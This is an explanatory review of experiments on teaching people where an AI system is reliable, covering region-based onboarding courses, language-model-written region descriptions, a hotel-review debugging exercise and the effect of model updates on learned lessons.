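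The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 50. One group took the course, which had nine examples. Another took a course with examples chosen by LIME, in which workers saw highlighted words and wrote down lessons but got no help in seeing where a region began and ended. The third took no course. Everyone then answered 15 questions, seven of which the AI would get right. The trained workers could leave a question to the AI but could not see its answer first, while the third group saw the AI's answers.

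The scores in the table give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| | Course on regions | LIME course | No course, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.2% | 52.9% | 57.6% |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Questions left to the AI | 55.2% | 45.4% | 48.9% |
| AI's score on those questions | 50.7% | 48.1% | 57.8% |

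People who took the course on regions scored about the same overall as people who took no course. This is hard to interpret because the untrained group saw the AI's answers and the trained group didn't, and seeing an answer helps people judge whether it is right. The experiment doesn't show what the course would add for people who also see the answers.

Comparing the two courses is more informative because both groups took the same kind of test. The group that learned about regions scored 5.3 points higher, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. Both courses included feedback, highlights and written lessons, so the difference probably came from how the region course chose its examples and showed what they had in common.

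Even so, people who took the region course were not good at choosing when to use the AI. The AI scored 46.7% over the whole test, which is what seven correct answers out of 15 would give, so its wrong answers earned almost no credit. If people had left questions to it at random, it would have averaged the same score on those questions. On the questions that trained people left to it, it scored 50.7%, which is not clearly better. These figures imply that they used the AI on about 60% of the questions it got right and 51% of those it got wrong.

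### People who wrote the right lesson

Because the AI was simulated, Mozannar and colleagues knew what each lesson should be. Of the 50 people who took the region course, 25 correctly identified the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question. For example, some wrote that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the LIME course, 14 of the 50 people got the lessons right, significantly fewer than in the region course (p = 0.02).

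In the region course, people with accurate lessons scored 62.8% on the test and the others scored 53.5%. The difference is statistically significant, but it doesn't show that learning the lessons caused the higher scores, because only the assignment to courses was random. Careful readers are more likely both to spot what nine examples have in common and to find the answer in a passage.

The detailed scores suggest that this explains much of the gap. People given accurate lessons scored 73.9% on the questions they answered themselves, while the others scored 60.6%. On questions they left to the AI, the scores were much closer, at 53.4% and 50.0%. By a rough calculation, only about a third of the nine-point gap came from using the AI less often when it was wrong, and the rest came from people answering better themselves. They may have done so partly because they chose more wisely which questions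 to answer themselves, but this can't be separated from reading skill in the data.

Mozannar and colleagues also note that people with accurate lessons often didn't follow them, even though their written lessons stayed on screen throughout the test.

### Lessons written by a language model

In their next study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues had a language model describe the regions instead of asking learners to do it. They also used real AI systems rather than a simulated one.

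Their method first records how people do a task alone and when they rely on the AI. A program then places similar cases close together and searches for regions where people would do better if they relied on the AI more or less than they do now. Each region must contain a reasonable number of cases, and the same decision must be best for most of them.

The language model describes a region after receiving 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The program checks the description by finding the outside case that fits it best and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for both. One region contained pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway and the darkness but not the lack of cars, because captions rarely mention what is absent. The program then found an outside picture of a busy city street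 at night, and the next description contrasted the clear highway with busy streets.

For each region, learners try a case and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read its description, see more cases from the region and learn how well people and the AI do there. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The main experiment asked people whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. People who had the AI's help saw its answer, its confidence and a box around any light it had found. In the other experiment, people answered multiple-choice, exam-style questions on many subjects from a collection called MMLU. They saw an answer and a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each experiment compared separate groups of people, with 50 in each group for the traffic-light task. Some people got onboarding, and some saw recommendations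 during the test about whether to use the AI's answer, with a description of the region.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, after examples and feedback only | 80.4% | – |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
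| With AI and recommendations, after onboarding | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 points, though the same paper also gives the gain as 5.2. The gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People also worked faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. The hotel studies made no such comparison, so their evidence for teaching map reading is weaker.

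The trained group also did better than people alone or the AI alone. Its lead was about 2.4 standard errors over the AI and about 1.9 over people alone, so this is probably complementary performance.

Everyone, including the people without onboarding, had read a card that gave the average accuracy of people and of the AI on the task, and the AI's accuracy on various kinds of image. For example, the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, 86% of those with none, and 62% of those with one to four. The 5.4 points are therefore what the lessons added to this short summary.

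### Practice or knowledge of the regions?

People in the onboarding group also practiced finding traffic lights in blurred photographs and got feedback on their answers. They may have become better at the task without learning anything about the AI.

The participants who got only examples and feedback provide a partial check on this. They practiced on examples from regions found by another method but never read a description of those regions. They scored 80.4%, 3.2 points above the untrained group, but the improvement was not significant. Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit of full onboarding came from more than familiarity with the task.

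Full onboarding beat the reduced version, which left out the descriptions, by 2.2 points, but the standard error was about 1.9, so the data don't establish a difference between the two. Taken at face value, the results suggest that examples and feedback accounted for more than half of the total gain and the descriptions for the rest.

The different regions probably explain little of those 2.2 points. In a computer test on the same kind of images, exactly following ten rules from the main method led to errors in 17.8% of cases, compared with 18.9% for the other method. If the gap between the two courses is real, it must come mostly from how people learned the rules.

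### Why onboarding did not help with the quiz

On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 0.6 points lower with onboarding. The estimate is uncertain enough that onboarding could have raised accuracy by about four points, but there is no evidence that it did.

Mozannar and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the AI was about 20 points more accurate than people, whereas on the traffic-light task they were about equal. Second, GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included remarks that the question lacked information or that none of the options was clearly right, which gave people a reason to doubt its answer even without a lesson about its weak subjects.

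The scores are consistent with this. Even without onboarding, people with the AI got 75.0% right, slightly more than the AI alone, so they were already combining its answers with their own knowledge fairly well. On the traffic-light task, people did slightly worse with the AI than without it, so a lesson had more to correct. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the kind of explanation, so these reasons are only plausible.

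The recommendations may even have hurt performance. People who saw them without onboarding scored 5.2 points lower than people who saw only the AI's answer and explanation, and they took about six seconds longer per question. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.101). On the traffic-light task, accuracy was 4.2 points higher with the same kind of recommendation, but that difference was not significant either.

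People who don't know what a recommendation is based on have to decide whether to trust it as well as the AI, which would explain the extra time. But adding recommendations didn't help even after onboarding had taught people what they were based on. On the traffic-light task, people given both onboarding and recommendations pressed the button for the AI's answer on 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% after onboarding alone, but they were less accurate. The AI was no better than they were on average, so using it more could help only if they chose images where it was more likely to be right than they were.

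### A debugging exercise on hotel reviews

The saliency tutorials on hotel reviews never showed the classifier making a mistake. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) used the same task but gave people an exercise in which the AI was wrong half of the time. They hoped people would learn to question both its answers and its explanations.

The 234 participants judged ten reviews, then worked through eight others, then judged ten more. For each of the 20 test reviews, they answered alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer with LIME highlights for BERT. The AI was right on eight of every ten test reviews, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Participants could open guidelines for spotting fakes at any time with one click.

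In the debugging exercise, participants recoloured words they thought were wrongly highlighted and said whether the AI's answer was correct. They then saw the right answer and the words they had missed. Three groups did this with the reviews in different orders, and a control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The table shows the results for the 177 people who did the exercise.

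| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Accuracy fell significantly. People accepted less of the AI's good advice and became no better at rejecting its bad advice. The results supported none of the researchers' predictions, and the order of the reviews made no significant difference.

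The exercise may not have caused the fall. He and colleagues compared the changes across all four groups, including the control group, and found no significant difference. The session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, so participants may have been tired by the second set.

But the exercise didn't produce the improvement the researchers hoped for, and its design offers some likely reasons. An AI that is wrong on four of eight reviews looks much worse than one that is wrong on two of ten. Participants already underestimated the AI, guessing it was right on about six reviews in ten, and their guesses barely changed. In the earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, simply telling people the model's true accuracy helped a good deal.

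Having participants correct the AI's highlights was also a doubtful way to teach them where it fails. He and colleagues chose the correct colours by hand, following the written guidelines. In one review, the feedback treated "I" as a neutral word that the AI had wrongly marked as deceptive. But the fake reviews in this collection do use "I" more often than the genuine ones, so the AI had picked up a real pattern that the guidelines leave out. Participants were learning where the AI departed from the guidelines, not necessarily where it misjudged reviews.

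Above all, the exercise taught people that the AI makes mistakes but not which kinds of review it gets wrong. That gives people a reason to distrust the AI in general, which is harmful when the AI is right 80% of the time and people do poorly at the task themselves.

### General lessons about AI

A course could instead teach people how machine learning works, without covering any particular model. Chiang and Yin (2022) studied such lessons in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites their work as evidence that AI literacy affects how much people trust and rely on AI systems.

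A lesson that only makes people more cautious about relying on a model can do harm when the model is accurate. In Leichtmann and colleagues' mushroom experiment, extra information about AI had no detectable effect on people's decisions. People who learn that models often fail on cases unlike their training data can't recognise such cases unless they also know what was in that data.

### What a lesson about failures needs

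These experiments suggest that teaching people about a model's failures works only if the failures have something in common that people can recognise. The simulated AI failed on whole topics, yet only half of the learners worked out which ones. In the debugging exercise, people saw mistakes and got feedback on them, but nobody had shown that the mistakes followed a pattern. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment, feedback alone helped people predict when a model would fail, and that model behaved in consistent ways that people could notice.

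People also have to be able to see the pattern before they know the answer. Drivers can see that a highway is empty or that it is night. Knowing that the AI does badly on images with one to four traffic lights is less directly useful, because counting the lights is harder than the task itself. Drivers could still learn that the AI often misses lights when there are only a few, and look again when it reports none.

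Finally, teaching people where a model is weak helps only if they can do better than the model there. If a model is right on 62% of cases in its worst region and people are right on 55%, they should still follow it. This is why Mozannar and colleagues searched for regions where people and the model differ, not just regions where the model makes many mistakes.

Feedback seems useful but not sufficient. Both courses in the Wikipedia experiment included it, but people did better in the course that also showed them the regions. On traffic lights, feedback may have produced more than half of the gain. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question, which would give people region descriptions, with or without feedback, while showing them the AI's answers.

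Onboarding needs failures that can be described, which could limit its use as models improve. The real question-answering model that the researchers set aside in 2021 still made mistakes, but most were too scattered to form a region large enough to teach, so a course could do little about them.

### When the model changes

A lesson about where a model fails can become wrong when developers update the model. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people's understanding of the AI has to change whenever the AI does. In the following example, which uses invented figures, half of the questions are about music and half are about football, and a person working alone gets 60% right on both. The lesson before the update is to use the AI for music and ignore it for football.

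| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on music | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy on football | 20% | 90% |
| Model alone | 60% | 85% |
| Person who follows the old lesson | 80% | 70% |
| Person who follows a lesson for the current model | 80% | 85% |

The update makes the model 25 points more accurate, but a person who sticks to the old lesson becomes 10 points less accurate, because they still ignore the model on football, where it is now very good, and trust it on music, where it has become worse. A person with no lesson who always followed the model would have gained 25 points.

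The automated method from 2023 makes writing a new lesson less work. Researchers can keep their records of how people do the task alone, since these don't depend on the model. They have to run the new model on the practice cases, find the regions again and have the language model describe them. The practice cases must not come from the new model's training data, or the model will look more reliable than it is. Researchers may also need new records of when people rely on the AI, because people who took the old course no longer have the habits of beginners.

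Learners then have to take the new course and give up the old rule, and none of these experiments tested how easily people do that. Someone who has learned to ignore the AI on football is also unlikely to notice that it has improved, because they no longer look at its answers there.
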